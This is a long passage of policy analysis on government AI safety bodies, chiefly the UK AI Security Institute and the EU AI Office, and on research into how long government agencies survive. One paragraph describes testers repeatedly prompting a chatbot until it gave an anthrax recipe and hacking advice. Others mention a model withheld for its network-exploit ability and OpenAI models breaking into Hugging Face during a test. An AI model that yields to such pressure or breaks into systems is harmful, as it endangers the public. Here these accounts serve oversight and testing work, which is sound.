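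Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT on his first day. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the functions that would move to the Cabinet Office. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce there to direct the government's whole AI strategy. The prime minister's decision was enough to move the institute, which shows how little its legal position protects it.

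The move brought the institute closer to power, but reorganisations cause delays and staff departures. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. It also cites industry estimates of a possible six-month delay to the government's AI work. The October Budget suggests that the institute kept the government's support after the transfer.

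The institute's leaders have changed several times, though Hogarth has been chair throughout. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, served as interim director. By the end of November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors (de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026)). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI when the Conservatives founded the institute, and he now helps run it under a Labour government. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team and advised the prime minister on AI. In September she became vice-chair and also took a post as security adviser to the new taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

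### What the staff can do

The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. A New York Times report by Satariano and Mozur, published in Arabic as *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives a total of about 100 employees. Both figures are well above the 28 to 43 people that the US centre's budget could pay for, but neither shows staff growth or vacancies. The institute also has priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which its own budget doesn't have to cover.

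Satariano and Mozur watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it supplied a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the latest version of ChatGPT. The institute says it has found serious weaknesses in every leading model it has tested. It reports them to the developers, who try to fix them and report back.

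In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it held back from general release because it feared the model would find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement. In another study, the institute found that two recent Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

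These tests depend on decisions made in the United States. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Washington at one point blocked foreign testers from new American models, and that the institute resumed its work only in the autumn of 2026, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Money and staff could not make up for the lost access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) said that the institute keeps Britain informed about American and Chinese progress but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

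The institute's influence on ministers peaked on 30 November 2026, when Burnham, speaking to a parliamentary committee, quoted a letter De Zoete and Burnikell had sent him. They had written that AI systems might improve faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, so the episode shows that ministers listen to the institute, but not that it could publish a warning they wanted to keep quiet.

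Burnham also expanded the institute's role. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies and help other countries test advanced models. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

### The promise of a law

Labour has not kept its promise to put the institute on a statutory footing. Kyle spoke of an AI bill in 2024, but Starmer's government then became friendlier to business, and no bill appeared. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October a member of the House of Lords asked about binding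 regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research.

The incidents of 2026 revived the subject but did not settle it. In September the government declined to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but said it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in his plans (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Burnham's November announcement offered companies the institute's help with independent testing, which they can refuse. Antony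 Declercq, who led the government's work on designing institutions for AI security regulation, has left for the research organisation RAND (RAND, *Antony Declercq*).

There is a case for leaving the institute as it is, because it recruits quickly, is close to the prime minister and has the trust of companies that might share less with a regulator. An arm's-length body would be further from ministers, whereas Burnham has just moved the institute closer. But under the present arrangement, any prime minister can move, merge or close it without a vote in Parliament, and any developer can stop cooperating. A law could remove the first risk. It could reduce the second by making tests a condition of selling a model in Britain, though it could not make the US government allow foreign testers to see a model before release.

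## AI safety institutes in other countries

The European Union already has the kind of law that British ministers promised but have not passed. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts binding duties on companies that develop AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties for the most capable models through its European AI Office. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, India and Australia have set up bodies that mainly test models and give advice. These bodies depend on a host institution, a fixed-term grant or the staff of existing agencies.

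### The EU AI Office

*Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set up the office inside the European Commission's department for digital policy, so that officials could start preparing before the AI Act became law. Like NASA's planetary defence office, it was created by an internal decision that the same institution can revise.

The AI Act gives enforcement powers to the European Commission, which exercises them through its AI Office. This made the arrangement more durable, because the Commission would still have to enforce the act if it merged or renamed the office. By contrast, the duties in the White House pandemic law lapsed with the director's post.

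The AI Office's safety unit, which oversees the most powerful models, had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the office, ran the unit in the meantime. In summer 2025 the unit published the code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, to head the unit.

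The decision that founded the office provided no new money. The office's officials had to come from the department's existing staff, "in the light of budgetary constraints". The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology that ends in 2027, paid for its contract staff and running costs. The duty to enforce the act has no end date, so the EU will have to find new funding for it in its next long-term budget.

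Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the UK institute's initial £100 million. The article did not include the number of years this funding covered, so it is not a reliable annual figure.

### Hiring against a legal deadline

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the office would start work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The table compares that plan with later staff counts.

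| Date | Whole office | Staff on safety or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (plan) | over 140 | – |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | – |
| End of 2025 (plan) | about 160 | – |
| 2026, before August | over 140 | over 40 in the safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | about 145 | 35 to 37 on the most powerful models |

The December 2024 figures come from *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was arguing for more than 200 staff to implement the act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave the first 2026 figures in a written reply to a Polish member of the Parliament, as reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The last total comes from a Commission official quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens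 AI-polis*. The safety unit probably did not shrink between the last two rows. Virkkunen may have counted support staff whom the journalists left out.

The office therefore reached its opening-day target well over a year late. In autumn 2025 it planned to recruit 35 more people by the end of the year, but about seven months after that deadline it had added only roughly 20.

Pay, hiring rules and slow recruitment all made it hard for the EU AI Office to hire staff. The advertised salaries, between $55,000 and $120,000 with very little tax, are good by the standards of European universities but far below what AI companies pay. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and Transformer reported that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the office for the UK institute in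 2025. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, though it had no statutory basis.

These figures suggest that a legal duty does not by itself produce staff, though it does make a shortage easier to point out. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, so politicians and researchers could compare the office's size with the work due on that day. Virkkunen had to answer for the numbers in Parliament. In the United States, nobody has a comparable duty to explain how many people work at the Commerce Department's testing centre.

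The EU AI Office grew by about 70% between December 2024 and July 2026, and the Commission planned further growth as its powers took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that 38 more people would monitor AI companies, and MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to add 53 staff. The two plans may overlap. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 75 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for 160 supervisors by 2030, more than twice as many.

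Some of the 53 would also do new work. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the act, in a text that the Council of the EU published. They would put the AI Office in sole charge of AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. They would also let the Commission charge companies for testing some high-risk systems before sale, a rare source of income outside the annual budget. Digital Policy Alert records a provisional deal on the package on 7 May 2026 and a later vote in Parliament of 423 to 57 in favour. The package also postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems.

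### Whether the office owns the risk

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU's AI Office has been able since August to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them itself, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. The British and American institutes need a developer's consent to do any of this.

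The office used its powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Sending letters takes few people, so checking the answers of a company such as OpenAI, or testing its model, will better show whether a unit of about 40 is large enough.

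The Commission has named four serious dangers from the most powerful models: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. The AI Office therefore has a legal duty to make companies address each of them, and a commissioner answers for the office. Of the bodies compared here, it comes closest to owning AI risk.

The EU AI Office's responsibility for AI hazards has two large gaps. The EU AI Act generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the New York Times reported that it was unclear whether the office could act (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The office's founding decision also doesn't give it the task of planning the response to a serious AI accident. The office watches for new risks and investigates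 companies, but another body would have to manage an emergency.

Under its founding decision, the European AI Office must also speed up the use of AI in Europe and support competitiveness. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, of which only two, for regulation and for safety, deal mainly with the AI Act. Britain gave the jobs of supervision and promotion to different officials. Combining them lets the office share expertise, but it also means that not all of its 145 staff work on supervision.

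Political pressure could weaken enforcement even if hiring improves. The Trump administration has objected strongly when EU digital rules affect American companies, and the New York Times reported that commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation. Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission not to spend all its supervisory resources on hacking and loss of control, because the act covers many other harms.

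### Institutes that depend on a host or a grant

The other governments chose cheaper arrangements that give their institutes no power over companies. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Body | Founding instrument | Money | Staff | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024; duties under the AI Act | €46.5 million, period unclear | about 145 | Enforcing since August |
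| Canada | Government announcement, November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | – | Publishing |
| Japan | Government decision, February 2024 | Host agency's budget | – | In the international network |
| South Korea | Government decision, November 2024; in law since January 2026 | Host institute's budget | – | In the international network |
| Singapore | Designation of a university centre, May 2024 | S$50 million for the centre, awarded in 2022 | – | Publishing |
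| France | Government announcement, January 2025 | Mostly members' own budgets | – | Publishing |
| India | Ministry announcement, January 2025 | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | – | Outside the international network |
| Australia | Government announcement, November 2025 | A$29.9 million at launch | – | In the international network; operation unconfirmed |

Canada has the clearest fixed-term grant, C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, which is less than the US centre's ceiling of US$10 million. Unlike the American offices, the Canadian institute does not have to secure funding every year. But no funding continues by default when the grant ends, so the institute will need a new decision by about 2029.

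Japan and Singapore placed their institutes inside existing organisations. Japan's belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. A host supplies buildings, payroll and experienced staff from the first day. It can also move the institute's staff to other work without announcing a cut, and outsiders would not notice unless the institute's figures were reported separately.

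South Korea's institute began in the same way, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. It has survived more political upheaval than the others in this group. The government opened it in November 2024, days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached him, and his opponent Lee Jae-myung won the election of June 2025. In January 2026 an AI law took effect that lets the science minister operate a safety institute.

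Under the Korean law, the minister "may" run an AI safety institute but doesn't have to. Even so, both main parties voted for the law while they were fighting over the presidency. That agreement resembles the British case more than the American one. Japan and Canada can't be compared in this way, because each has changed prime ministers but not governing parties since founding its institute.

Australia was late to create an institute, announcing one in November 2025 and planning to open it in early 2026. The UK AISI's article *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia among the countries with such bodies. This is weak evidence that the institute is operating, because the international network had listed Australia since 2024, a year before the announcement.

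### Networks of existing bodies

France set up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) without creating a new legal entity. The institute brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it. Within its national AI programme, India set up a hub that commissions work from universities and other partners.

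By the definitions used here, INESIA is a coordinating office without an operating programme of its own. This makes it hard to abolish, because there is little to close and its members would keep their own budgets if it closed. It is also easy to neglect, because each partner has older duties and none is solely responsible if the joint work stops.

In 2026 INESIA published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access to models and expertise. It recommended first working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look.

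### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The launch followed a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul that May. The network described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and itself as a way to start "a new phase of international cooperation" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

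A little over a year later the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members' own politics probably mattered too, since the British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names.

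The practical change was smaller than the name implies, because the founders had also wanted common ways to test models. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* described the new focus as the science behind evaluation. In summer 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators. The guide builds on guidance from NIST and covers choosing tests that fit the question, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs.

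Membership in the network has not protected institutes from having their purpose changed. The American institute had a new name and purpose within seven months of the network's launch in San Francisco, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head, according to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026). Ministers also renamed the UK institute, another founding member, and narrowed its remit. Nor has the network ensured that its members share information. The Canadian institute argued in 2026 that evaluators should publish as much as possible, holding back only details such as test questions about weapons. That year the renamed US centre stopped publishing its main results, and the US government temporarily blocked foreign testers, including its British partners, from new American models.

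None of this is surprising, since the network exchanges methods and has no say over its members' budgets. It may still help small institutes such as Singapore's and Canada's by giving them an audience and a programme of joint work that their own governments might not provide. Both were still publishing with "safety" in their names in summer 2026, and no founding member had left by then, even though the Trump administration has resisted international rules on AI. It is not possible to say whether either institute would have fared worse outside the network, and India's, the only one discussed here that is not a member, is too different in design to serve as a comparison.

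Some governments want a body with a stronger mandate. Finland and Norway have led a call for an international organisation to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the call, and the EU has backed it.

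## What studies of agency survival find

The planetary defence, pandemic and AI offices are too few and too young to show how long such bodies usually last. Political scientists have counted how many government agencies ended over much longer periods, nearly all of them in the US federal government. The highest yearly termination rate they found is twelve times the lowest, mainly because they counted different kinds of agency.

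### How often agencies end

Many scholars once believed that government agencies almost never die. To test this, Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, checked which of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. Only 27 of about 175 (15%) had gone, a termination rate of about 0.3% a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different result. He used the United States Government Manual, the official directory of federal bodies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gave the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover a combined 6,550 years of agency life, so about 3.8% of agencies ended in an average year.

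Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, removed agencies meant to be temporary from the same data and corrected some entries, but the rate hardly changed. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied an earlier group, the 63 bodies the government set up during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Sixteen still existed in 2007.

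| Study | Bodies counted | Ended | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Agencies in executive departments in 1923, checked in 1973 | 27 of about 175 | 0.3% |
| Lewis | Agencies created 1946–97 | 251 of 426 | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | The same, without temporary agencies | 227 of 398 | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | New Deal bodies created 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 47 of 63 | 2.5% |

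Small differences in yearly survival rates add up. After fifty years, 85 of every 100 agencies would still exist at Kaufman's rate, compared with about 14 at Lewis's.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied programmes instead of agencies in *After Enactment* (2010). They followed all 2,059 federal domestic programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, changes and closures, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that programmes in the study had a 4% to 5% chance of being restructured or ended in each year of their first decade. That figure is not comparable with the rates in the table, because it includes programmes that survived in a different form.

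Government agencies may end more often than businesses. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, compared 21 published counts and was surprised to find the highest average death rate in the US federal government. The comparison is weak because she excluded groups with unusually high death rates, such as newly founded firms, and most of the business studies she used covered established industries such as newspapers. She also edits the journal that published the article.

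### Why the rates differ so much

Kaufman compared lists of agencies from two dates, so he missed any that opened and closed in between, such as one founded in 1935 and closed in 1945. He also left out bodies outside the executive departments. Many of the agencies he included carried out old core functions of the state, which governments seldom abandon. His 0.3% is a reasonable estimate for long-established bureaus but a poor one for new agencies.

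Lewis followed each agency from its first year, which corrects the main fault in Kaufman's method. But the agencies he studied were younger on average than Kaufman's, and young agencies are more likely to end. He could not say whether agencies founded before 1946 had lasted longer, though he thought people might believe so because they remember only the ones that still exist.

The results also depend on how a study defines an agency's end. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a new name alone or the transfer of a whole agency to another department. Boin and colleagues also counted mergers and splits. Under all these definitions, the work usually continues after the agency ends. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining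 duties to a new board in the Transportation Department.

None of these rates applies directly to an office of twenty people inside a larger agency. Lewis excluded advisory bodies, research institutions, and offices too small for the Government Manual. The National Security Council's biodefence unit and NASA's planetary defence office are the kind of office that is too small for it. Such offices are easier to close, so their closure rate is probably higher than 3.8%, but nobody has measured it.

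The studies also record only formal endings. By Lewis's definition, the White House pandemic office survived 2025 although it had no staff, and the US AI Safety Institute survived its change of name and task because it stayed in the same agency. Carpenter and Lewis considered treating an agency as ended if budget cuts had made it ineffective, but decided against it, partly because they thought such cases were rare and often came just before a formal ending. Their data stop in 1997, and the other counts stop in 1973, 2003 and 2007, so none includes the staff cuts of 2025.

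### A hostile successor

A change of party in the White House is among the best-supported predictors of an agency's end. Lewis compared each agency's situation in every year with the politics of the year it was founded. The risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president at the founding. The risk also about doubled when one party held both the White House and the House of Representatives, since an agency then had fewer defenders able to block its closure.

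Agencies were most at risk of termination when control passed completely from one party to the other. Lewis estimated that such a change more than tripled the risk, raising it by 236%, and made an agency about 20% less likely to last ten years. The White House pandemic office was in this position from January 2025, because a Democratic Congress and president had created it and Republicans then held both branches.

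Separate data on programmes show a similar pattern. According to Good Authority's *The Policy Consequences of the 2010 Election*, the chance that Congress would end a programme doubled when the party that had passed it lost 10% of its seats in Congress, and fell by 80% when that party gained 10%.

Some agencies end because their findings offend powerful people. Lewis described the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose cotton price forecasts had angered members of Congress. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it and gave its work to two other bodies. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Republicans said they wanted to save money, but many also resented the office for moving into subjects such as health care. Offices that forecast disasters or test commercial products run a similar risk.

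But agencies also end without a hostile government. Of the closures that Boin and colleagues counted among the New Deal bodies, 83% happened while Democrats, who had created all of the bodies, held both the White House and Congress. Some of the bodies had been set up to relieve poverty and unemployment and lost their purpose when the Depression ended. Timing partly explains the 83%, because Democrats held power without a break for the first dozen years, when more than half of the bodies closed.

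Party is also a crude measure of hostility. Lewis treated every president from the other party as unfriendly to an agency, but Labour kept the UK institute that the Conservatives had founded. The figures average results for hundreds of agencies, many of which a new president had no particular wish to close.

### Law or executive act

Lewis found that agencies created by Congress were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. If Congress created about half of all agencies, his average rate of 3.8% a year implies roughly 2.5% for those agencies and 5% for the rest. At those rates, about 78 of every 100 agencies created by Congress would last ten years, compared with 60 of every 100 others. This rough calculation ignores other differences between the two groups.

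Carpenter and Lewis made a finer comparison, which bears on offices like NASA's and the Commerce Department's. Compared with agencies that presidents created by executive order, agencies that department heads created by their own orders had about 32% less risk of termination, and agencies created by law had about 65% less. Agencies created by executive order were apparently the most vulnerable, probably in part because a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders on the first day.

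Other studies are less clear on whether a basis in law helps agencies survive. Kaufman found no difference in survival between agencies with and without one. Boin and colleagues found that New Deal bodies Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for the bodies' other features. Their study covered 63 bodies, which may be too few to detect an effect of that size.

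Part of the advantage may also come from political support. Congress tends to write laws for agencies that already have many supporters, who would probably defend them even without a law. A law that creates an office with little support may therefore protect it less than these averages suggest.

### Age

Carpenter and Lewis argued that an agency's risk of being closed should start low, rise and then fall, whereas an older theory held that agencies are weakest at birth and grow safer every year as they win allies. Carpenter and Lewis reasoned that a politician who has just created an agency knows little about how it will perform and learns more only from rare events such as a scandal or a visible failure. Because closing the agency is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse, the politician waits for more information until the bad news outweighs the expense of closing it by a clear margin.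 Few agencies reach that point in their first year. The risk later falls because the worst agencies have gone and the rest have a record.

The data mostly fit this account. The risk of termination peaked between the second and fifth years. The odds in the fifth year were about double those in the first, though a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. The later decline is better supported, with odds in the ninth and tenth years less than half of those in the fifth. The pattern remained when Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party, so elections alone do not explain it. In 2026, the pandemic office and the AI institutes were all within the period of highest risk, while NASA's office, at ten years old, had passed it.

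Carpenter and Lewis also tested the common claim that governments close agencies to save money. They found fewer endings when the federal deficit was large, which fits their theory that closing an agency has its own costs. This result is tentative because it weakened when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year.

### Size and place in the hierarchy

Size is a poor guide to survival, although many scholars expected large agencies to be safer. Lewis used a separate line in the federal budget as a sign of size. Agencies that had one ended about 13% less often, a difference well within the range of chance. The size of an agency's budget had no clear effect either. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) argues that what matters instead is how large politicians believe an agency to be.

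The evidence on distance from the president is inconsistent. Boin and colleagues placed the New Deal bodies on a five-point scale, from the president's own office to government corporations and bodies outside the executive branch. Each step away from the president appeared to lower the risk of termination by about 20%, but the effect disappeared when they allowed for the type of work each body did. In another model, distance raised the risk for about the first four years and lowered it afterwards.

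Organised supporters may matter more than either. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to an active network of groups around it. Four cases are too few to prove this, but the explanation also fits NASA's asteroid telescope, which contractors, scientists and senators supported.

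### Why prevention has few defenders

Voters give politicians little reason to spend money preparing for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but it made no detectable gain from spending on preparedness.

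They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. If that is right, elections push governments towards the less useful kind of spending. The exact figure is uncertain because places that receive preparedness money may differ from others in ways that affect their losses. The National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit organisation, estimated in 2019 that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save about $6 per dollar. Both estimates suggest that the government spends too little on preventing disaster damage.

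Later research qualifies the idea that voters are short-sighted, finding that they can remember help for longer than one campaign. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) studied the German government's response to the Elbe floods of 2002. The response raised the governing party's vote share in flooded areas by about seven percentage points that year, and a quarter of the gain remained three years later. Because the study concerned relief, it does not show that voters reward prevention.

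Voters may also have a sensible reason for ignoring preparedness, because successful prevention leaves them little to see. An official who says a budget prevented a disaster may simply be defending the budget. People support prevention when asked, as the Pew survey on asteroids showed, but few choose a president on that basis.

These findings apply only indirectly to small hazard offices, because the hazards they handle are too rare for voters to learn from. But an office with a budget of $10 million can survive without broad voter support if a few members of the right committees back it, or if an industry or profession asks for its funding every year.

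### What the usual protections achieve

A law is the best-tested protection against formal closure, but it protects an office's staff much less. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, dismissing nearly all its staff and moving its remaining programmes to the State Department, although a 1998 law had made it a separate agency and Congress had not voted to abolish it. Presidents seldom went so far in earlier decades, so the counts from that period may overstate the protection that a law gives the pandemic office today, or would give the AI testing centre if Congress codified it.

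The survival studies offer little evidence that a separate budget line helps an agency survive. But they measured whether agencies formally ended, not how much money they received, so they do not contradict the case of the White House's coordinating offices, where a separate line kept money flowing under a stopgap law.

Minimum spending is harder to evaluate because none of these counts tested it. Lewis suggested that budgetary devices and specific instructions in law might work better than an agency's structure, but he left the question for others to study. A minimum stops an agency head from giving an office less than Congress intended if it is set in a binding law and the executive branch obeys that law.

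Money that does not depend on annual votes has helped some bodies but can still be withheld or reduced. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but Mick Mulvaney requested none when he ran the bureau, and in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it may draw by nearly half. Congress also set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks over the ten years from FY2004. Later Congresses moved some of that money to pandemic influenza and basic research. Still, opponents have to pass a law to remove multi-year money, whereas an annual budget runs out unless supporters renew it.

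According to Boin and colleagues, Lewis's later work found that agencies lasted longer if they stood outside existing departments, had leaders with fixed terms, and limited how many of those leaders could come from one party. Among the New Deal bodies, however, those led by a board or commission were at greater risk for about the first six and a half years and at less risk after that. Independence from other agencies was also a disadvantage at first, but became an advantage after about five and a half years.

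One plausible reason is that a young independent body has no parent department to defend it and has not yet won its own supporters. Boin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their sample comes from a single presidency. Legal protection for independent boards has also weakened. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several boards while they challenged their removal in court, although the law allowed dismissal only for cause.

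### The cost of protecting an office

All these devices also protect agencies that do their jobs badly. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which many US lenders failed, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had supervised them, and divided its duties among other bodies. Stronger protection would have made that harder. Boin and colleagues warned that an agency with no fear of closure may lose its reason to adapt, and that voters' representatives would lose a way to correct it. Lewis later complained that presidents inherit more and more agencies that they can hardly control.

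The problem is worse for a hazard office, because poor performance is hard to see. A planetary defence office that neglects its plans looks the same as a good one until an asteroid approaches. A protected office could keep its staff and budget for decades while its exercises became routine and its methods went out of date. Regular outside audits can reveal some of these failings. In 2014, NASA's auditors found serious weaknesses in its asteroid work that no impact had exposed.

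An expiry date is the usual compromise, since Congress must then decide again whether to keep the office. Eleven of the New Deal bodies began with one. They lasted about 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the rest, but Boin and colleagues found that expiry dates had no statistically significant effect on survival once they allowed for other features. Some bodies outlived their expiry dates. An expiry date is particularly risky for an office with few supporters, because Congress can end the office by failing to vote.
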